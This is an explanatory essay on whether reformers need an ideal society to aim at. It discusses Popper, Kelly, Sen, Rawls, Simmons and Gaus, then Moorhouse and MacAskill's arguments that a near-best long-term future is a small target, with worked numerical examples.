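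## Improving things step by step, and whether an ideal helps

Amodei reversed his advice about how fast to develop AI while his picture of a good future stayed almost the same. If the same picture can fit opposite policies, perhaps reformers don't need one. Some philosophers think people should find the worst problem they can see, fix it, then look for the next. Others reply that people who work this way can't tell whether they are making progress or heading for a dead end.

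### Removing the worst evils first

Popper called this approach piecemeal engineering. In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, he advises people to choose the most urgent evil in their society, patiently persuade others that they can get rid of it, and use direct means to do so, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum income or building hospitals. He objects to choosing today's reforms to suit a plan for a wholly good society, but not to large reforms. He sees no reason why an international court and police force couldn't restrain countries as national ones restrain criminals.

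One of his reasons is that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. Anyone can talk to the victims of unemployment or disease, but we know ideal societies only from our own dreams and those of poets and prophets. This is convincing about famine and cholera, but less so about abortion or eating meat, where one side sees a great evil and the other sees none. Many slave-owning societies didn't count slavery as an evil, so their reformers could have worked through a long list of problems without addressing it.

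Another reason is that people make mistakes and need to be able to correct them. Philosophy Now's *The Open Society Revisited* explains that, in Popper's view, the first solution people try always turns out to have flaws. Suppose a government introduces unemployment insurance and finds that people stay out of work for longer. It can change the rules and see whether that helps. If it had introduced ten big reforms at once, any one or more of them could be responsible, leaving 1,023 possible explanations (2^10 − 1).

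In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper adds that people who rebuild a whole society find it hard to hear about their mistakes. Any sweeping change hurts somebody, so the planners get used to ignoring complaints, including justified ones.

Popper's argument about violence starts from the idea that political action is rational only if it serves a final aim, so planners must settle the aim first. Science can't settle what people should aim for, and people with rival ideals can't always settle it by argument, so the planners have to win over their rivals or crush them. The work also takes a long time, and if people's ideas change and the aim changes halfway, the sacrifices made so far may have led in the wrong direction. The planners can avoid this only by stopping people from changing their minds, which takes propaganda, censorship and force.

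This argument is strong against anyone with the power to impose a fixed plan, but weaker against people who are willing to revise their ideal. However, an ideal they expect to change is a poor reason for making large sacrifices now.

### A little better every year

The futurist Kevin Kelly reached a similar view through optimism about technology. According to *Protopia* (Eklof, 2024), he coined the word "protopia" in a 2011 blog post because critics kept calling him a utopian, although he had never found a utopia he would want to live in. In *Slouching towards Protopia*, Kelly describes protopia as a state that is better today than it was yesterday, though perhaps only a little. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Technium*, he says that each new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, so any progress has to come from the small difference between the two.

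Kelly told Big Think that nobody would notice if the world became 1% better overnight, but that everyone would notice the effect of a 1% improvement every year. At that rate the world would be twice as good after 70 years and 2.7 times as good after a century.

The sum assumes that another 1% improvement is always available. A country may reach a point where every change it could make in the next year would leave it worse off, but a combination of changes over twenty years would leave it much better off. Kelly's rule doesn't cover this situation.

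### Comparing societies without knowing the best one

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the best-known argument for doing without an ideal. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he points out that you can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. In the same way, people can know that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like.

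Sen also doubts that people could agree on what perfect justice requires. He imagines three children who each claim a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. Each has a good argument, and reasonable people may never agree on which is best. They could still agree that giving the flute to any of the three would be better than throwing it away.

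Sen was arguing mainly against John Rawls, who set out principles for a perfectly just society in which everyone follows the rules. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that such an ideal provides "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of the injustices people face. He thought people could recognise that slavery was wrong without a theory, and he would have rejected any theory that allowed it. But he thought they needed principles to judge harder cases and an aim to guide reform over several generations.

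Ideals are not much use for measuring how just a society is. Suppose the ideal society has no oppression. To tell which of two real societies is closer to it, you have to work out which has less oppression. Once you know that, you can say which is better without mentioning the ideal.

An ideal may be more useful for choosing a route, as the philosopher A. John Simmons argues in reply to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). If you want to reach the highest peak in a range, climbing the nearest one may take you further from it, and you may have to come all the way back down. So knowing which of two lesser peaks is taller doesn't tell you which to climb.

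Suppose a government wants free health care for everyone and starts by subsidising private insurance. More people can now see a doctor. But the insurers grow rich, their customers get used to short queues, and both groups oppose the free service when the government proposes it.

Simmons takes from Rawls three tests for policies on the way to a just society. A policy must be morally permissible, which rules out jailing the insurers. It must be politically possible, so enough people must support or at least tolerate it. It must also be likely to succeed, which for Simmons means bringing society closer to full justice as well as relieving the immediate problem. He would accept a policy that passed all three tests even if it made society less just for a while.

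Sen has a good answer. To avoid the mistake about insurance, the government has to know that a free service would be much better and that subsidies would make it harder to introduce, but not whether a free service would be part of the best possible society. Simmons's argument shows that reformers need to look further than the next step, but it doesn't show that they need an ideal.

### Closer to the ideal but worse off

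Copying an ideal one feature at a time can also do harm. Sen describes someone who likes red wine best but prefers white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general version of this point, known as the theorem of the second best. If an optimum requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

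Suppose buyers value the *Q*th tonne of a chemical at 100 − *Q* dollars. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage through pollution. The *Q*th tonne is then worth 30 − *Q* to society as a whole, and the total benefit of making *Q* tonnes is

*W* = 30*Q* − *Q*²/2

This is highest at 30 tonnes. A monopolist who doesn't pay for the pollution earns (80 − *Q*)*Q*, and so produces 40 tonnes. Competing firms would keep expanding until the price fell to $20, at 80 tonnes. A pollution tax of $50 a tonne would reduce the monopolist's output to 15 tonnes and the competing firms' to 30.

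| | Tonnes made | Total benefit ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | 400 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | −800 |
| Monopoly with pollution tax | 15 | 337.50 |
| Competition with pollution tax | 30 | 450 |

The ideal economy has both competition and a tax on pollution. If a country has a monopoly and no tax, introducing competition alone is disastrous, because firms then make far too much of the polluting product. Introducing the tax alone is a smaller mistake. It cuts output too far, because the monopolist's high prices were already limiting pollution.

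The theorem gives idealists reason for caution. A society without crime would need no police, but abolishing the police is not a step towards it. The theorem is also a problem for piecemeal reformers. A careful reformer would try competition, notice the pollution and reverse the change, then try the tax and reverse that too. This would do no lasting damage, which is what Popper wanted, but the reformer would go back to $400 each time and never discover that $450 was possible.

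### Many hills

The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed the comparison with mountains in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures a map of all possible societies, with similar ones close together and more just ones on higher ground. If the features of a society didn't affect one another, the map would show a single smooth hill. People could reach the top by improving one feature at a time, without knowing in advance where it was. But features do affect one another, as competition and the pollution tax do, so Gaus expects a rugged landscape with many peaks.

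He borrowed this model from biology, and it can have many peaks. Suppose a society has ten features that can each be present or absent. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible societies, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one feature. In the extreme case where the features interact so much that each society's justice is in effect random, each society has a 1 in 11 chance of being more just than all ten of its neighbours, so about 93 of the 1,024 would be peaks. People who changed one feature at a time, and only when that made their society more just, would stop at the first peak they reached, which would probably not be the highest.

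In that extreme case an ideal would not help either, because people could not judge how just a society was by how close it was to the ideal. An ideal is most useful if the landscape is rugged enough to have misleading peaks but regular enough for people to find their way. Even then, Gaus thinks people would know far more about societies like their own than about very different ones. It is hard to predict what a new tax will do, and much harder to predict how people would live if laws, families and forms of property were all different.

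This leads to what Gaus calls "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him on the two options, which are "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and pursuing a much less certain ideal. In *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Holbo (2016) sums up Gaus's advice as climbing whatever mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one from there.

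A society could try to see further by including people with many different points of view. But these people will also disagree about what to look for, as the symposium's introduction explains. Gaus accepts this disagreement and would let groups pursue different ideals under shared rules and learn from one another. His proposal is close to Nozick's framework for utopia.

### The dead end and the valley

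Suppose a society's justice stands at 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. A nearby reform would raise it to 55, but no further improvement would be possible from there. The ideal scores 100, and reaching it requires a period in which justice falls to 25.

Popper would choose the reform because it helps people who are suffering now, and he thinks "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". Kelly would presumably agree, since the reform is an improvement and the fall to 25 is not. If the society improved by 1% a year, it would get from 40 to 55 in 32 years and then stop improving.

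Sen's method could support either choice. If people compare only the next steps, 55 is better than 25. But they could also compare whole histories, and thirty years at 25 followed by centuries at 100 might be better than staying at 55 for ever. They wouldn't need to know whether some other society would score even higher.

Rawls would keep 100 as the aim. He would accept a loss of equal basic liberties on the way only if it was necessary for everyone to enjoy them later. Simmons would refuse the reform because it closes the route to the ideal, and would go through the valley if that passed his three tests. If it didn't, he would have to decide whether to wait at 40 for a better route or settle for 55. Gaus would probably take the 55, unless people had unusually good evidence about what lay beyond the valley.

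If the figures are reliable and only the total matters, the answer depends on time. Suppose the valley lasts *t* years and people add up the scores over *T* years. Going through it is better if

25*t* + 100(*T* − *t*) > 55*T*, which means *T* > 5*t*/3.

With a valley of 30 years, the gains would therefore outweigh the losses after 50 years in total. But many people who lived through the valley would die before they saw any benefit. Popper would reject this calculation because he thinks nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness.

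### When the ideal is a guess

Now suppose people aren't sure they can reach the ideal, and will remain at 25 if they fail. Let *p* be their chance of success, and ignore the time spent on the way. Trying is better than the reform on average if

100*p* + 25(1 − *p*) > 55, which means *p* > 40%.

If they could return to 40 after failing, a 25% chance of success would be enough. How easily people can undo a mistake therefore matters almost as much as how good the ideal is.

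A reasonable-looking plan can easily have less than a 40% chance of taking people somewhere they still want to be. Suppose they are 70% sure that the ideal institutions would work, and that in each of three decades there is a 20% chance that they change their minds about the aim. Their chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 36%. People do change their minds about ideals. In a Niskanen Center essay on Gaus, one writer describes once believing that justice required a society with no state, and using that belief as a compass. The writer now calls pure political ideals predictions based on guesswork.

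The figure of 100 is probably too high as well, because people choose an ideal for looking better than the alternatives. Suppose they compare 100 distant societies that would all really score 60, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best-looking society will seem to score about 98 by luck. If people spend 30 years at 25 to reach it, they will end up only five points above the nearby reform and will need 210 years in total to make up the loss.

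Simmons and Gaus disagree less than they seem to. Simmons supports only policies that are likely to succeed, and if Gaus is right about how little people can foresee, very few long detours toward an ideal are. They disagree mainly about how much people can know, although Simmons would still want people to remember the ideal in case a better route appeared.

Critics also doubt that people often face Gaus's choice. Many reforms, such as giving women the vote, relieve a present injustice and make later reforms easier.

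### Institutions that learn

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett apply this debate to the distant future. They agree that people can't predict very much, so reformers don't necessarily need a blueprint for distant institutions or a series of steps towards it. They suggest making institutions "better at getting better" instead, for example by helping people experiment and learn from the results.

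In the earlier example, a few towns might try out the ideal institutions for ten years while everyone else stays at 40. Suppose there is a 36% chance that the ideal is achievable, and the trial shows whether it is. The whole society can then go through the valley if the ideal is achievable and take the reform if it isn't. The average long-run score is 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 55, or about 71, compared with 55 for taking the reform immediately and 52 for heading immediately for the ideal. Everyone outside the trial spends ten years at 40 when they could have been at 55, but this is a small loss if society lasts for centuries.

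Some ideals are hard to test in this way. A town can try a new kind of school, but not a treaty between all the world's governments, and a ten-year trial may not reveal how people will feel after fifty years. People in towns where the experiment failed would also have lived under worse institutions than their neighbours. Still, the example shows how someone could care a lot about the long run without committing to a destination. Viatopia, which Forethought presents as a third option, is a more ambitious version of the same idea.

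Learning also takes time. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) distinguish urgent from patient reform in the abstract of *Longtermist political philosophy*, an earlier version of their chapter. Patient reformers can wait generations for institutions to improve. But if an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI might kill everyone within decades, people first need institutions that can prevent that, even if those institutions aren't especially good at learning.

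Popper could accept this. His 1947 address begins with the fear that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade or so of the war. People don't need an ideal to want to prevent such a disaster. But preventing it doesn't quite fit his advice to concentrate on evils people are already experiencing, so piecemeal engineers need to forecast future harms as well as respond to complaints about present ones.

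This arithmetic is even more problematic when applied to the distant future. If the ideal were worth 10,000 instead of 100, a 0.3% chance of reaching it would justify the risk of remaining at 25. Schmidt and Barrett discuss a similar problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives saves 1,000 lives on average, so by this reasoning it is better than saving 100 people for certain. Anyone who imagines a big enough future can then justify almost any present sacrifice.

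Popper anticipated this, saying that no amount of promised happiness, and no number of generations enjoying it, could justify treating one generation's misery as a mere means. If he meant that numbers never matter, he went too far, since a small tax now is surely worth paying to prevent a disaster that would kill millions later. But he was right to be suspicious of calculations in which a guess at one enormous number outweighs everything people know.

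### What people are owed on the way

*The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) describes how strongly the comparison with mountains has influenced this debate. The comparison can make the route look less important than it is. A mountain is equally high whichever path you take, but how a society reached its present state can matter in itself. Two countries could end up with the same laws, wealth and freedoms, one after its citizens voted to accept thirty years of hardship and the other after its government deported everyone who objected. Even if the two outcomes are equally good, the second country wronged the people it deported, and they don't benefit from its later prosperity.

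Schmidt and Barrett explain why justice can conflict with plans for the distant future. Justice concerns what people owe to particular others, such as compensation for somebody they have harmed. The usual case for benefiting distant generations is that it would do a great deal of good, not that it is owed to anyone in particular. So a government can't settle what it owes to people it has harmed by making their great-grandchildren rich.

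Legitimacy, a government's right to rule, raises a further problem. Some theories base it on the consent of the governed, others on fair democratic decisions, and others on laws that every reasonable citizen could accept. If most citizens don't want to go through the valley, a government that forces them to lacks legitimacy under the first two kinds of theory and probably under the third, however good its forecast is.

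Schmidt and Barrett counter this with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its first premise is that good consequences largely outweigh other moral considerations when enough is at stake. Choices between institutions that affect the distant future involve enormous stakes, so consequences should largely decide them. The first premise is plausible in an emergency. Many people accepted severe restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and even Nozick thought that preventing a moral catastrophe might override people's rights.

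But emergencies are supposed to end. The distant future will always be at stake, so a government could use this argument to keep emergency powers forever. Schmidt and Barrett think this endangers the future as well as the present, because such a government might make bad values permanent. They also report that few theorists think a state can become legitimate just by doing enough good.

The conflict may often be smaller than it seems. People who profit from unjust institutions tend to block improvements, and free societies are probably better at noticing mistakes. Schmidt and Barrett mention one attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, which found that democracies do better. This is only a correlation, and it could be partly because many democracies are rich.

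People who refuse to enter the valley and choose 55 also impose a choice on others, because their descendants will live in the dead end without having voted for it. Some philosophers think governments therefore have to justify themselves to future people too. Others reply that future people can repeal any law they dislike. That is true of most laws, but not if the reform really has closed every way out.

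### Are long-run visions especially dangerous?

Karnofsky opposes the idea that the ends justify the means, but he doesn't see why people who describe utopias should be more prone to it than people with strong views about what should be legal today. Many people already treat present policy as worth fighting over. He also thinks planning can be valuable even when the plans turn out to be useless.

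He is right that describing a good society needn't hurt anyone. Popper said he had no objection to political ideals, only to making politics serve them. An ideal can also help in modest ways, by suggesting reforms nobody had considered or drawing attention to problems people have got used to. Someone who imagines a society in which men and women share the housework equally may notice how unequally it is shared in their own home. And governments have committed many atrocities in the name of present security, without any theory of utopia.

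If a minister promises that a tax cut will create jobs within a year, voters can check then. But a planner who promises a wonderful society in two centuries can describe every failure as part of a temporary decline before things improve. People who propose such a plan could reduce this danger by saying beforehand how bad things will get and for how long, what results would persuade them to abandon it, and who will have the power to make them do so.

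## How small a target is a near-best future?

In the example of the dead end and the valley, the nearby reform scored 55 and the ideal 100. Those figures are imaginary, but the real gap between an ordinary good future and the best one affects how much people need to think about ideals. If most peaceful, prosperous futures would score 95, people could concentrate on avoiding disaster. If most would score 2, a civilisation could last for a billion years, with its people content, and still miss nearly all the value it could have achieved.

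In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that low scores are much more likely. They compare humanity to the crew of a ship looking for an uninhabited island. The crew will easily find an island that is large and close, but to reach a small one they will have to navigate well or send out enough boats that one of them gets there. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the size of the island, and a companion essay is about the crew.

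### Measuring value with gambles

Their scale runs from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best feasible future, which they place at the same 99.99th percentile that MacAskill uses in defining viatopia. They value any other future by finding an equally good gamble between those two outcomes. A future has a value of 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A near-best future scores at least 0.9 and a mostly-great one at least 0.5.

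This gives "half as good" an unusual meaning. If a wonderful future scores less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than the wonderful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem bizarre. They add that even if the gamble is better, it might be wrong for anyone to take it on everyone else's behalf.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the scale to what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would accept this future immediately, but Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether it would even count as mostly great.

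### What a common-sense utopia could get wrong

They expect hidden flaws partly because past societies normally had them. For most of history, people lived with slavery or the subjugation of women, often without seeing anything wrong. Today an opponent of abortion, a campaigner against factory farming and a socialist each see a moral catastrophe that many of their neighbours don't.

The utopia might be too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and on the total view a civilisation that filled them with good lives could be worth billions of times as much as the smaller utopia. Nobody in the smaller utopia would notice the loss, because the missing people would never have existed. On a critical-level view, the danger could instead be creating too many lives. Suppose society creates vast numbers of digital minds, each for a single task, and then switches them off. Their short lives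 might all be happy but still fall below the critical level, and so together make the world worse.

A future with digital minds could also go wrong in other ways. People might own them, which may be wrong even if the minds enjoy their work. Their lives might be pleasant but far worse than they could have been. And if they could vote, they might soon outvote people, which would be a disaster if there is something special about human values.

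Theories of wellbeing mostly agree today on what helps people, because health and money let them feel better, get what they want, and pursue knowledge and friendship. A civilisation that could design minds from scratch would have to choose among these aims. It might build "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no friends and learn nothing. A hedonist would think this outcome excellent, while an objective list theorist, who values things like knowledge and friendship for their own sake, would see almost nothing of value in it. If the civilisation built rich and creative lives instead, the hedonist would consider that an enormous waste.

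People also have to decide how to divide up space. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, a few of the most determined may end up with almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many shares will go to people who waste them. Ann, who wanted to leave one galaxy untouched, might think settling any galaxy was a mistake.

Impatience could do as much damage. In a version of an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, people value each year 2% less than the one before. They would accept a benefit now even if it meant losing half as much every year starting 200 years from now, because they would value the total loss at less than half the gain. If civilisation lasted a million years and every year mattered equally, the real loss would be about 500,000 times the gain.

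The examples in this list make it plausible that people who act on the wrong theory will do badly by the standards of the right one. They don't show that any single theory is hard to satisfy, because nobody holds all these views at once. A hedonist, for instance, needn't worry about unequal shares of space if everyone is blissful.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The claim that value is fragile would follow if the value of a future were a product of several factors, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it may be. Suppose there are ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and a future scores 0.8 on each. If its value were the average, it would be 0.8. If its value is the product, it is

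0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If a future's value is the product of ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scored 0.9 on every factor would have a value of only 0.35. It would need about 0.93 on every factor to reach 0.5. A single low score can also bring the value close to zero. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

To see how rare good futures would be, Moorhouse and MacAskill score each future by multiplying five random factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, and one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. Only about 1.5% score at least 0.24, half that level.

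They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression or chronic pain, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. One problem can spoil other things in this way, but many goods don't work like this. Someone with no ear for music can still have an excellent life.

The result also depends on treating the five factors as independent. They might not be, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be better at dividing up space. In the extreme case, where each future scores the same on all five factors, about 13% of futures reach half the value of a one-in-a-thousand future, which is still a small target but almost nine times as large as when the factors are independent.

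A more serious problem is that no factor can be negative, so the worst possible future in the model has zero value. Real futures could be much worse, for instance if people spread suffering animals or badly treated digital minds across the galaxy. Allowing negative scores would break the model, because two bad scores would multiply to a good one (−0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25). Subtracting the suffering separately would make more sense, but then the average future might be worse than extinction.

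The series mostly sets negative futures aside. Moorhouse said in April 2026 that he and MacAskill did this to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. That is a reasonable way to limit an essay, but it means readers can't use the model to judge whether a larger or more powerful civilisation would be good.

### Theories that are hard to satisfy

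Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if, by its standards, very few futures would be mostly great unless people made a serious effort to bring about the best one. They call a theory "easygoing" if many futures would qualify.

The total view is fussy because it is roughly linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a society that filled every galaxy would have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way to reach a near-best future. The best use might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If the best use is more than twice as good as nearly every other, a civilisation that chose one of those others would achieve less than half of what was possible.

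Moorhouse and MacAskill think a gap of this size is likely, because in many areas, including wealth, city size and scientific citations, a few cases far exceed the rest. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's memories of intensity are weak evidence about what other kinds of mind could feel, and a civilisation that searched carefully might find many uses of its resources that are close to the best.

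Moorhouse and MacAskill think that putting an upper limit on value usually fails to avoid fussiness. It would work if a common-sense utopia came close to the limit, so that more galaxies added little.

If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity may add only a tiny amount to the total, because the universe may be so large that it contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. So even if value levels off eventually, doubling humanity's resources would still roughly double its contribution, and the theory would be as fussy as a linear one.

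The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose a theory counts good and bad things separately, with a limit of +1 for the good and −1 for the bad, and a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5. A civilisation around all 10^22 reachable stars might use one part in 10^22 of its resources for something terrible. The good things would bring it almost to +1, but the bad things, one star system's worth, would count for −0.5, so the total would be at most 0.5. On this theory, people could reach a near-best future only by eliminating almost every trace of evil.

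A theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit can be easygoing. But under such a theory, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them scores 0, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would make that future mostly great. It seems strange that one star could matter so much among millions of galaxies.

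Such a theory may also favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad things can get. If the best feasible future scores 1 and the worst scores −10,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out an almost certain chance of the best.

Theories that limit only humanity's contribution have another drawback, however they combine good and bad. They can favour one action over another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

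These problems are serious, but linear theories have an equally serious one. On a linear theory, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. This is the fanaticism that Schmidt and Barrett worry about. Someone could reasonably find this implication harder to believe than anything an easygoing theory implies.

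### How much depends on the scale

The scale requires every pair of futures to be comparable, which Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge is a substantial assumption. Someone who thinks a happy Earth and a galaxy of unfamiliar minds are too different to rank cannot use the scale.

The scale also combines how good a future is with how much risk is worth taking to get it. Most people would refuse to swap a common-sense utopia for a coin toss between something better and extinction, and on this scale, refusing means giving the utopia a high score. They could give it a low score only by trusting a theory about the value of galaxies over their own judgement about the gamble.

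It is also unclear how to combine theories when nobody knows which is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three that seem equally likely. The first has no limits on value, the second has limits in both directions, and the third has only an upper limit. They score a common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is about 0.53, which makes the utopia mostly great by this method.

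They reject the method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unlimited theory's weight in comparisons between options of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. The methods they prefer give that theory more influence, which makes the target small again.

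Two people who agree about every theory and every probability could still give opposite practical advice if they use different methods. Suppose a safe policy has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold policy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. On the simple average, the safe policy is far better, and the bold one is much worse than extinction. Under a second method the two policies are almost equal, and under a third the bold policy is far better.

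A low score also doesn't mean a future is bleak. Moorhouse pointed out in April 2026 that a common-sense utopia could be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible future and still be far better than today's world. Its joys and discoveries could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

### Would people aim at it?

A small target isn't always hard to hit, because people can aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether people would similarly aim for a near-best future.

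The simplest way to reach a near-best future would be for most people with power to discover what is good and want to bring it about, whatever it turned out to be. Someone who would keep trying to end poverty even after learning that something else was better doesn't have this motive. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a dictator might acquire this motive, given good enough conditions.

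People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason for hope. But these help with almost any aim, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more. Forethought compares this to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They must still be close together, but they might not be after 100 miles.

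Past moral progress is weak evidence too, since people naturally judge earlier values by their own. Some of that progress also happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't protest, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad logic, but people might not follow their advice. Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if an adviser told them that, after thousands of years of reflection, they would care no more about their partner than about a stranger.

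People may not become much more generous as they get richer, even though each person can use only so much food and housing. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wants also have no limit. Two people might each want to own more galaxies than the other, much as Bostrom's billionaires compete over yachts.

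It also matters whether there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people avoid learning it, or learn it and don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people have little reason to end up with the same values. To share the same values, even two hedonists would have to agree on exactly which experiences were best and what kind of mind should have them.

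This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree. But if there are no moral facts, the size of the target depends on what each person would want after reflection. MacAskill says that if people's values don't converge, his own would probably be closer to present-day common sense. In that case a common-sense utopia might give him most of what he wanted, and the target would be large for him.

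### Trade and threats

People may not need to agree if they can trade. They could divide up space, as in stratified utopia, or share the same resources. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom might create minds that are both blissful and wise.

Similar groups may have less to trade than dissimilar ones. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have almost nothing to offer each other, while either could make a deal with environmentalists. Two linear theories are also likely to have little to trade, because each has its own best use for every galaxy.

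The outcome would then depend on how much each group started with. Forethought guesses that people with the right altruistic values would be about ten times as common among those with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If they were 0.1% of the population, they would be about 1% of that group. With equal shares and no useful trades, they would control about 1% of the resources.

Threats could make bargaining worse than no bargaining. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used for something good. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have.

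Even a few threats that people carry out could do enormous damage. Suppose a fraction *q* of all resources goes into carrying them out, everything else goes to the best possible use, and a unit spent on harm is *w* times as bad as a unit spent well is good. The value of the future is then

(1 − *q*) − *wq*

Forethought gives MacAskill's tentative estimate that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. If this weight, *w*, is 10, spending 5% of resources on threats reduces the future's value from 1 to 0.45. At just over 9%, the future is no better than extinction.

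If people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on theories with a low enough limit on value, though not on linear ones. If they couldn't, trade would probably do so only on theories that subtract bad from good before applying the limit and don't give the bad much extra weight. Forethought concludes that preventing threats may be worth large sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system strong enough to do it. Few people have published research on this, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

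Trade also works only if power is spread widely enough that someone with good values has some of it. Even then, a majority could ban whatever a minority valued most.

### Survival or quality?

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* compares the gains from making humanity more likely to survive with the gains from making the future better if it does. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that, if it survives, the future would on average achieve 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible value.

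| | Chance of survival | Quality | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Perfect quality | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72% |

Raising quality from 10% to 100% would therefore do 36 times as much good as making survival certain. Raising it to 12.5% would do the same amount of good as making survival certain.

Forethought cites a survey of AI researchers and two sets of forecasts to support the claim that most people expect humanity to survive. These record beliefs that nobody can check against past extinctions. In a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says the 20% risk is only an illustration and his own estimate is a little lower. The risk includes extinction and anything else that leaves humanity permanently with a nearly worthless future. If quality is 10%, improving it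 offers a larger gain than reducing the risk as long as the risk is below 90%.

The 10% figure is a judgement based on the two essays. MacAskill used to think the figure was below 1%. Some of the arguments about agreement and trade moved him to about 10%, and after further analysis he lowered his estimate slightly, to between 5% and 10%. With survival at 80%, the ratio is 396 if quality is 1%, 36 if it is 10% and 4 if it is 50%. Someone who expects a common-sense utopia and values it at 80% would get a ratio of 1.

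Quality and survival may also be connected. A world that only just avoids destroying itself is probably badly run, so the futures people save by preventing extinction may be worse than average. And if the average surviving future were worse than extinction, making survival more likely would do harm.

The ratio compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. Suppose a project could remove 1% of the risk, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.2%. To do as much good, a project to improve the future's quality would need to raise that quality only from 10% to 10.025%. But nobody could measure such a small change or be sure it was in the right direction. Giving digital minds more rights, for example, might prevent a moral catastrophe or cause one. By contrast, people already know some ways to make survival more likely, such as watching for new diseases.

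MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view. He claims only that work on quality is roughly as important as work on survival, partly because far fewer people do it. Such work would also have to make a lasting difference, and he argues that it can in a separate essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

### Aiming at a small island

In April 2026 a reader asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim at an island they will probably miss. The reader suggested that it might be better to improve the ship, so that society keeps moving to better parts of the sea even if it never reaches the best one. The reader also mentioned Gaus's similar advice about mountains.

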